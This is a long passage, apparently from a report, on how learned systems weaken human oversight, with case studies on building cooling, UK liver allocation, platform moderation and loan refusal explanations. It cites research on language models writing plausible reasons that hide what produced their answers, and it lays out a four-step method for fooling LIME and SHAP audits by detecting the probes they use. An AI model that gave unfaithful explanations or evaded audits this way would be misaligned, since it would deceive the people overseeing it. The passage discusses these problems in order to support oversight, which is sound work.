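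A replay would have been misleading here. The written rules had rarely varied some settings, so a network trained on the old records could predict energy use well while ignoring those settings, and would then be useless for choosing them. Luo and colleagues discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They discarded the old records and trained only on data the controller had produced by experimenting on the live plant, even though the old records were about ten times as plentiful.

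### The rules that stayed

Written rules still controlled much of the plant. They determined how many chillers ran, because stopping one too early could leave the building short of cooling for two hours. The learned controller also did not set the chillers' rotation order, which engineers could change only every few weeks.

The 59 written limits on settings were firm, because the software considered only combinations that met all of them. The 24 written limits on sensor readings gave less protection, because they depended on the networks' forecasts, and a bad forecast could let the plant break them.

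Writing the limits was also difficult. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, while others were so tight that the old control sequence broke them too. Because the old rules were readable, engineers could compare them with the new controller's limits, and they found several overly strict limits that ruled out sensible actions in the old rules.

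The written sequence ran the plant unless an operator switched on the learned controller. The plant returned to the written sequence automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a set amount or produced no permitted action. Staff at either company could also turn the controller off at any time if they disliked what it was doing, and it could resume only after Trane switched it back on.

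Some of the controller's choices would have looked wrong to an operator. In one case, the water had to stay at or below 45°F, but a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F too high. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F and saved energy. If a technician had recalibrated the sensor, the learned correction would have been wrong until the controller retrained on new readings.

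### Newer trials of learned controllers

Most research on learned building controllers is done only in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies tested a controller in a real building. It also describes one of the better live tests, which Silvestri and colleagues ran for a two-month cooling season. Their controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller in the comparison, without using more energy.

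In another building, researchers compared a learned controller with ASHRAE Guideline 36, an industry-standard set of rules. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the official experiment began on 13 February and that the team updated the controller on 7 March and again on 13 March. Such updates are sensible, but they leave only a short test of the final version. Learned control doesn't always outperform rules, even in simulation. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a learned controller that could not adjust individual valves kept to the desired temperature range less well than the Guideline 36 rules.

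Evidence from data centres has improved since Google reported in 2016 that neural network recommendations had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted that figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a learned controller deployed at four large coal-fired plants in China. It raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.52% within about an hour. This gain is relative to the plant's starting values, so it can't show how well the controller works with worn equipment or how much of the gain lasts.

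### Costs and rare failures

The effort a live trial takes depends mostly on how quickly results accumulate. The cooling plants produced nearly 300 readings a day, while the Swedish dispatch centres needed almost four years to collect 1,245 usable choices. Stanford's design took little effort because it used records the hospital already had, but its results applied only to patients near one threshold.

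None of these trials ran long enough to provide much evidence about rare disasters. A controller that runs on alternate days for three months is in charge for about 45 days. Even if nothing serious goes wrong in that time, serious failures could still occur on as many as 1 day in 15, by the rule of three. The written limits and the off switch are therefore a large part of the safety case, and removing them after a successful trial would leave the building running a system that nobody had tested.

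The dispatch and cooling trials also kept the rule-based systems in use. Swedish nurses used theirs throughout, and the cooling plants returned to their written sequence every other day, so engineers would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. After a permanent switch, the old sequence might go unused for years while the equipment changed, and operators could find, when they needed it, that it no longer suited the plant.

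## Records after replacement: liver allocation and content moderation

Slow or rare harms may appear only after a new system has completely replaced the old one. By then the operator is collecting results on everyone the system affects, often for years. But nobody uses the old system any more, so there is nothing to compare those results with. The UK's scheme for allocating donated livers has more than seven years of such records. Online platforms have automated moderation for longer, and they choose many of the figures they publish.

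### From a severity score to a benefit score

Until March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, offered most livers to the transplant centre for the donor's area. Doctors there chose the patient, mainly by how urgent each case was. They could measure urgency with UKELD, a severity score that, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, came from data on the survival of patients on the UK list. It needs four blood results:

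UKELD = 5.395 ln(INR) + 1.485 ln(creatinine) + 3.13 ln(bilirubin) − 81.565 ln(sodium) + 435

INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with an INR of 1.5, creatinine of 80, bilirubin of 60 and sodium of 135 scores about 56, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the waiting list. The old score was also a formula fitted to data, but a doctor could work it out in a minute with a calculator.

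In November 2013 a working group began looking for a better system for allocating livers. The group had to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation behind the choice. The simulation used past registrations that were not used to build the models, and ranked patients by need, by expected survival after a transplant, or by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference, or "benefit", did best.

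The result was the Transplant Benefit Score, which the software calculates in five steps from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

1. It multiplies the patient's details by fitted weights and adds them up to get a risk *r*.
2. It turns *r* into a survival curve. If a reference patient has a chance *S*(*t*) of being alive after *t* days on the list, this patient's chance is *S*(*t*) raised to the power *e*ʳ.
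3. It adds up the daily chances over five years. The total, M1, is the number of days the patient can expect to live in that time without a transplant.
4. A second formula, which includes the donor's details, gives M2, the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after receiving this particular liver.
5. The score is M2 − M1, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

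For example, suppose the reference patient has a 90% chance of surviving a year on the list. For a patient with *r* = 0.69, *e*ʳ is about 2, so the chance is 0.9² = 81%.

The new system replaced doctors' choices only in part. Livers from donors declared dead after their heart stopped still go to a centre, which chooses the patient. These livers have accounted for about a quarter of transplants since 2018. Patients with certain rarer conditions, such as severe itching from liver disease, wait in a separate queue that receives about 10% of the livers reaching this stage of the national scheme.

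### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues, who include the scheme's own statisticians, report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Survival after a transplant was no worse, and patients lived longer after joining the list, so the scheme had met its stated aims.

The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure was 10–11% before the switch and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Roughly 950 adults join the non-emergency list each year, so the scheme may have spared about 40 or 50 people in its best year, but it did no better than the old system in its worst.

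Covid disrupted some of those years. Between March and July 2020, centres could give a liver to any urgent patient instead of the one the software selected, and four centres later temporarily stopped adult transplants. Donor numbers, surgery and the mix of patients also changed.

The early fall in deaths has more than one possible cause, because the switch both introduced the score and moved livers from regional to national lists. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues accept that the new system saved more lives, but suspect that national sharing explains some of the gain. If one group of centres had used a national list ranked by UKELD for a year, analysts could have used the record to separate the two effects.

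### Five years is a short time for a young patient

The score counts only the next five years because the developers did not have longer follow-up data readily available. M1 and M2 therefore cannot exceed 1,826 days, and a patient who would live another 40 years after a transplant gets no more credit than one who would live another five.

Researchers in Edinburgh modelled the effect using the records of 1,808 patients ill enough to join the list. The table shows medians, so the last row is not exactly the difference between the two rows above it.

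| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the old measure, but the older patients scored nearly twice as high on the new one. Ranking patients by the years they would gain over a lifetime could reverse that order. For example, a younger patient who would live 30 years with a transplant and three without would gain 27 years, while an older patient who would live 12 years with a transplant and one without would gain 11.

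The third row also shows that almost everyone does well in the five years after a transplant, so M2 hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant, although predicting survival afterwards was supposed to be its advantage over the old system. NHS Blood and Transplant's own figures support this conclusion. Its May 2020 paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, tested which factors still predicted survival in newer data. For patients without cancer, age predicted survival on the waiting list but not after a transplant.

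Waiting times changed accordingly. Before the switch, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and by 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. (The gap had roughly quadrupled, not the wait itself.)

This may not be a fault, because the older patients were more likely to die soon. After the switch, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change favouring one group would disadvantage another. A longer horizon would save more years of life but might mean more deaths on the list, and data cannot settle which matters more.

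The predictions are open to doubt, though. Doctors give transplants to many of the sickest patients, who then drop out of the waiting-list data, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. A hospital replay has the same problem when treatment prevents the outcome being counted. The Edinburgh researchers also found that the severity scores used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries did not favour older patients.

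In 2015, three years before launch, a patient group objected to the five-year limit in an official consultation because the limit undercounted the years a younger patient stood to gain. Seeing this problem required asking what the score was predicting, but it didn't require data from after the switch.

### A fault that neither formula showed

The cancer problem was harder to see. The software uses one set of weights for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, and another for everyone else. The first set came from 660 registrations and the second from 3,859. Researchers found that when they added cancer to a patient's record and changed nothing else, the patient's predicted survival on the waiting list went up.

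Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. There may have been some reason to give them lower priority. A reader replying to Narayanan and colleagues cited doctors who argued that some cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. But those reasons would not justify predicting that the same person would live longer with cancer than without it.

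The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that these patients were getting few offers, and the Liver Advisory Group agreed in November 2019 to review the problem. Statisticians refitted the weights to records from 2010–2016, a period in which survival on the list had improved for most diseases. Clinicians thought the new scores looked right for cancer patients but wrong for everyone else, so the team sought more data. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights in October 2022, nearly three years after agreeing to the review and four and a half years after launch. In May 2023 it made another correction, setting the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer formulas.

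For comparison, an untested software change in September 2019 altered how many patients appeared on the matching lists, and staff removed it after eight days. A fault that changes a list's length is probably much easier to notice than one that makes a score too low but still plausible.

The formula was public throughout, which helped specialists. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team built a web application that calculates the score, and he co-wrote a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that described the cancer fault. But even specialists could not find this fault by reading the weights. Pollack and colleagues could look for odd kidney rules one at a time, whereas here each set of weights looked reasonable and the error appeared only when someone scored the same patient with both.

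Publication helped patients and their doctors much less. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*' account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health service staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She used Harrison's application to work out how her age affected her score. Doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

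### The redesign

NHS Blood and Transplant held a formal review in 2025. Seven patient organisations responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They welcomed the fall in deaths but complained that the weight given to each factor was still unclear, and they asked whether the 2022 correction had worked for cancer patients.

The draft recommendations that autumn went beyond new weights to propose a simpler score based on need, a public calculator and an appeals process. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable and would include quality of life if possible. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply to the draft, endorsed these changes but objected that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.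 It wanted centres to keep control of the livers outside the national scheme until the new scheme was shown to work, because doctors had used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

According to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review had finished by December 2025, and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter. The scheme therefore still used the benefit score at the start of 2026, with a simpler replacement planned.

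### How platforms find posts to remove

Liver allocation has an undisputed outcome to measure, since a registry can count deaths. When a platform removes a post, it can usually check the decision only against another opinion about whether the post broke the rules.

The oldest moderation tool is the keyword list, which blocks any post containing a listed word. Anyone who has the list can predict the result, including its mistakes. In 1996 AOL's filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe from registering because the town's name contains an obscene word. Keyword lists also miss misspellings and block posts that complain about a slur along with posts that use it as an insult.

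Hash matching detects copies of known images and videos. The software reduces each banned file to a short code and compares it with the code of every new upload. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA tolerate small changes like resizing. In a simplified version with eight-digit codes, 10110100 and 10110110 differ in one place, so a system that allows two differences would treat them as a match. The comparison is easy to follow, but outsiders usually can't inspect the list of banned files, and the software can't detect new images that aren't copies of files on the list.

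A moderation classifier is a learned model that estimates the probability that a new post breaks a rule. Developers train it on posts that human reviewers have labelled. The platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

Even an accurate classifier can make many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest removes 900 bad posts and 999 harmless ones.

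### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home, and the company let its software remove more videos without a person checking them first. Its enforcement reports show what changed between the first and second quarters of 2020.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | about 11.4 million |
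| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube said in August that it had expected this. It had chosen to remove too much rather than too little for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In September Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing reviewers back because they made finer judgements than the software.

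These figures are good evidence that automated removal became less accurate, but they don't give the error rate. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. YouTube had mostly stopped issuing penalties to channels for videos removed without human review, which gave their owners less reason to appeal. If every removal that nobody appealed was correct, about 1.4% of all removals were mistakes. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of all removals were mistakes. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the published figures don't narrow it much.

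People were also uploading different videos than usual that quarter, and YouTube was writing new rules on medical misinformation. To measure the effect of automation alone, YouTube could have sent a random sample of flagged videos to reviewers throughout the quarter and compared their decisions with the software's.

### Meta's retreat

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that automated systems on Facebook and Instagram would focus on serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, instead of looking for every kind. For less serious violations, the company would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also require more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it.

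Kaplan reported that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. He gave no method for this estimate, which supported the decision he was announcing.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Part of such a fall comes from removing fewer posts, since a company that removes half as many will make half as many mistaken removals even if its judgement has not improved. Removing fewer posts should also leave more violating posts up. Meta tracks these by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content.

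Those increases are small, at one to three extra views in every 10,000, and Meta attributed the rise in bullying partly to a surge in March. But prevalence counts only views of posts that break Meta's rules, and the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the same month that it changed enforcement, so posts that the new rules allow are no longer counted.

### Comparing platforms under EU law

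The EU's Digital Services Act makes it somewhat harder for platforms to choose which figures to publish. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have had to file a statement of reasons in a public database whenever they remove or restrict a post. Each statement records whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision, so researchers can compare how much platforms rely on automation.

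In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. The platforms differed greatly in what they removed and how. They also filled in the form differently, and many entries were inconsistent, with X's the most inconsistent. Some of the apparent differences in automation may therefore come from how the platforms reported their decisions.

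The database also doesn't record whether a decision was right. Platforms must publish error rates for their automated tools in separate reports, which have followed a common template since early 2026. Even with the template, two companies' error rates are comparable only if both companies checked similar samples of posts against similar standards.

### Models that read the rules

Language models can automate moderation differently. The platform supplies its written policy and a post, and the model generates a verdict on whether the post breaks the policy, with an explanation. Kaplan said Meta had begun using such models for a second opinion before some removals.

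In 2023, OpenAI described one way to set this up. Policy experts label a small set of posts, and the model labels the same posts after reading the policy. Where the labels differ, the experts read the model's reasons and rewrite the policy if they find it ambiguous. OpenAI reported that this could cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run with their own policy.

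Policy-reading models restore part of what was lost when classifiers replaced written rules. An ordinary classifier learns its standard from thousands of labels, and nobody can read that standard. With a policy-reading model, managers, reviewers and users can all read the same text, and the company can change it without collecting new labels.

But a person reading the policy still can't work out the decision by hand. Suppose the policy bans "praise for a violent attack" and someone posts "He had it coming" under a news report. Two careful readers might disagree about the post, and neither could predict the model's decision without running it. If the company changes "praise" to "praise or support", staff can't list the affected posts in the way a ward can list what changes when it alters one row of NEWS2. The change may also affect posts unrelated to the new words.

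The model's explanation doesn't close this gap, because it may not describe what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models often switched to (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. A moderation model could likewise flag a post because of the writer's dialect but cite a clause of the policy as the reason.

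A platform can test how closely a model follows a written policy. It can reword the policy without changing its meaning and count how many decisions change. The number should be close to zero. It can also delete one clause and check that only the posts covered by that clause get a different decision. If the model fails these tests, the written policy is a poor guide to what the platform removes, and publishing it would mislead users about the rules applied to their posts.

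A model that passes may still not be the most accurate choice. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform the model, so a platform may have to give up some accuracy to use a policy that people can read.

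## What people can no longer check, contest or repair

Staff at a platform that uses a policy-reading model can still read the rules but can no longer predict the decisions. These abilities are two parts of oversight capacity, which the table divides into seven because a learned model can weaken some parts without affecting others.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the rule before it takes effect | A lung specialist reads a draft warning score and sees that it penalises a safe oxygen level |
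| Predicting a decision | A nurse works out that one more point will trigger an emergency call |
| Tracing a decision afterwards | A loan officer finds the rows of a scorecard that cost an applicant most |
| Contesting a decision | An applicant shows that a late payment on her file belongs to someone else |
| Changing one clause | A hospital adds an oxygen scale for some patients and leaves everyone else's score alone |
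| Noticing a failure | A committee sees that liver patients with cancer are getting few offers |
| Working without the system | Nurses add up the score on paper when the computers go down |

### Reading the rule before it takes effect

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that explanations matter as much to the people who make and revise rules as to the person refused a loan or a benefit, who is the usual focus of debate. In large organisations, a legislature or a board sets the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators (judges, loan officers, nurses) apply the criteria to cases. Rulemakers tend to find the gaps in a rule when they have to explain it. Their explanation also lets the people who set the goals check whether the rule serves those goals, and lets adjudicators tell when a case falls outside what the rulemakers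 had in mind.

Strandburg points out that a judge can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing the reasons for it. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence can't sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing what the recommendation already reflects. Doctors have the same difficulty with warning scores. NEWS doesn't include age, so a doctor can allow for it by responding sooner to a patient of 90. A doctor who does the same with eCARTv5, which includes age, may be counting it twice.

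An organisation can still explain much about a learned model in ordinary language, including the outcome it predicts, its inputs, its training records, its test results and how staff should combine its output with their own judgement. If the organisation doesn't know these things, it is usually because of a confidentiality agreement with the developer. How the model combines its inputs is hard to explain.

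Strandburg's main example of why this matters is a project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger. A readable model rated asthma patients as low risk. Hospitals had routinely sent those patients to intensive care, where they did well, so the records made asthma look protective. Doctors and data scientists on the project could have foreseen this but noticed it only when they read the model. A more accurate neural network trained on the same records had presumably learned the same pattern. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those records contained the pattern too.

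Strandburg's claim that researchers could not have detected the problem in the neural network seems too strong. They could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. Researchers found the cancer fault in the UK liver score in roughly this way. But somebody has to suspect asthma before running this test, whereas a person reading a list of rules comes across it without looking for it. The case shows that reading rules can catch a dangerous fault that accuracy tests miss, but not how often it does. Reading a rule doesn't always expose its faults, since the Ombudsman who read Robodebt's rule approved it.

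### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The best experiments on legibility supported it less strongly than its advocates might have expected. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Participants saw the model in one of four forms, with either two or eight inputs and with the weights either visible or hidden. The researchers chose apartments for which the four forms almost always gave identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

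In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two inputs with visible weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's prediction. Visible weights did not help when there were eight, and the people who saw those eight weights found the model harder to predict than the other groups did.

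Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model with its weights followed its advice no more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and no visible weights. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model's were more accurate on average.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was invented to test whether people could catch a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however odd the combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed the cause of the error. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave the same result. For a less strange apartment, with one bedroom and two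 bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. A hospital could easily copy both ideas by asking nurses to record how concerned they are before they see a score and by flagging patients with unusual combinations of readings.

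These experiments are strong evidence that people can more easily predict the output of a small, readable model, and that readability alone doesn't make them notice a bad output. They are much weaker evidence about auditing, because the participants were members of the public, paid up to $2.50, who judged one apartment at a time. A specialist who spends a week looking for faults in a scoring table has a different task and might well benefit from seeing the weights.

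### Explanations produced afterwards

When staff can't trace a decision through the model, they often turn to a post-hoc explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered versions of a case and estimate how much each input contributed to the output. A third, Anchor, produces an if-then rule that is supposed to account for the decision. Siala and colleagues tested Anchor and found that it can give two rules that both apply to the same case but point to opposite answers.

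Different explanation methods also give conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared several popular methods on the same models and found that they often identified different inputs as most important, or ranked them differently. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem at work and had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. A lender facing the same problem could choose whichever explanation sounds best.

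A dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the details of a case and measuring how the model's output changes. Many of these altered cases look unlike any real person, so a model can often detect them and treat them fairly while still discriminating against real people.

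1. The developer trains a detector to tell real cases from altered ones.
2. When a real case arrives, the system uses a biased rule, such as deciding by race or sex.
3. When an altered case arrives, the system uses a harmless rule.
4. The explanation software sees mostly altered cases, so it reports the harmless rule.

The method fooled LIME more reliably than SHAP. It shows that manipulation is possible, but not that any lender has done it. An auditor could defeat this version by changing one detail at a time in real applications, though a better detector might then recognise the altered applications too. An auditor with access to the system's code would probably notice the detector.

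### One refused application

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the lender's scorecard requires 60 points out of 100. The figures are invented.

| Factor | Her record | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in past two years | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | 82% | 5 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | 12 | 20 |
| Recent loan applications | 3 | 8 | 15 |
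| Debt payments as a share of income | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 45 | 100 |

She is 15 points short. She lost 25 points for card use and 15 for the late payment, so the lender gives those as its main reasons for refusing the loan. If the late payment belongs to someone else, correcting the record brings her to 60 and she gets the loan. If it is hers, she could pay down her cards until she earns all 30 points for card use, which would take her to 70.

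Now suppose the lender uses boosted trees and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 12%. A typical approved borrower has no late payments and low card use. To keep the arithmetic short, assume she differs from that borrower only on those two inputs.

| Late payment | Card use | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 6% |
| No | High | 8% |
| Yes | Low | 10% |
| Yes | High (the applicant) | 20% |

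Her risk is 14 percentage points above the typical borrower's, and the lender has to divide those points between the two inputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory, called the Shapley value. It introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one adds:

late payment = [(10 − 6) + (20 − 8)] ÷ 2 = 8 points

card use = [(8 − 6) + (20 − 10)] ÷ 2 = 6 points

The notice would therefore list the late payment first. If the lender instead compared her with approved borrowers who had one late payment and low card use, whose risk is 10%, she would differ from them only in card use. Card use would then get all 10 points and the late payment none, so the notice would no longer list the late payment as a reason. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons, and the arithmetic is exact in both.

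Scorecards have a milder version of this problem. If the average applicant gets 22 points for late payments and 12 for card use, she is 12 points below average on the first and only 7 on the second, which reverses the order of her reasons. But the points stay the same whichever comparison the lender uses, and she can use them to work out what would get her the loan. In the boosted model, the effect of paying down her cards depends on whether she has a late payment. If the model has a hundred inputs, only someone who can run it could tell her what would help.

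### The duty to give reasons in the United States

US law required lenders to explain refusals to applicants long before lenders used boosted trees. The explanations of banks' capital models, by contrast, are for regulators. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and does not accept "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as one. Under its official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must cite factors the system actually scored and can't leave out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

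In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied lenders' duty to explain adverse credit decisions to learned models. It told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

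The Bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Most of what the circular required came from the Act and Regulation B, which stayed in force, so the lender in the example still has to give specific and accurate reasons. But the Bureau no longer backs its warning about explanations like SHAP's.

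The Bureau then amended Regulation B in 2026. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three main changes, which took effect on 21 July. None concerns the reasons for a refusal, but one removed the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending policy for its unequal results without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. A challenger could make that case from approval figures alone, without understanding the model. Removing the test therefore weakens a way to contest decisions that would have worked equally well against a scorecard or a neural network.

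Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's late payment more than one whose data are correct but whose score is unreasonable.

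### The European ruling

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer might not be able to pay.

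The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company might comply by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

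This standard differs from legibility and is in some ways more useful to an applicant. The UK liver score would probably fail it if the hospital only sent patients the published formula. The boosted-tree lender could come closer to meeting it by rerunning its model without the late payment and telling the applicant that her risk would have been 8% and she would have got the loan. That answer comes from the model and doesn't depend on dividing up the 14 points. But the lender still chooses which changes to report, and could pick one that she can't make.

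Applicants therefore lose only part of their ability to contest decisions. They can no longer check the lender's reasons for themselves and have to rely on whoever can run the model. A court or regulator can restore some of that ability to check by ordering the lender to rerun the model with different data.

### Changing one clause

If a new law barred lenders from counting medical debt, a lender using a scorecard could delete that row, much as a hospital can change one row of a warning score. A lender using boosted trees would have to remove the input and retrain the model. Other inputs that often go with medical debt, such as accounts in collection, might then take over part of its effect, and scores might change even for applicants who never had a medical bill.

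This follows from how the two kinds of system work, but the evidence from practice is only a handful of case histories, and not all of them favour written rules. TCAS II and the UK liver score were both slow to correct, although specialists could read TCAS II's rules and the liver score's formulas. Both had many interacting parts. How easily one clause can be changed probably depends more on how separate the clauses are than on whether a person wrote them. For example, the overlapping rules that Siala and colleagues studied would be awkward to amend one at a time.

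A lender can also measure the effect of a change to a learned model by scoring last year's 100,000 applicants with the old and new versions and listing every decision that differs. Staff can examine that list without understanding how either version works. But the list won't show how the change would affect kinds of applicant who didn't apply last year, which a person could work out by reading a scorecard.

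### Working without the system

People can also lose the skill to do the job themselves. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

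The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The cause is uncertain because this was a before-and-after comparison and the clinics' work changed during it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have faded too far for the software to make up the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics with the highest rates at the start had the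 largest falls, a pattern that chance variation tends to produce. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

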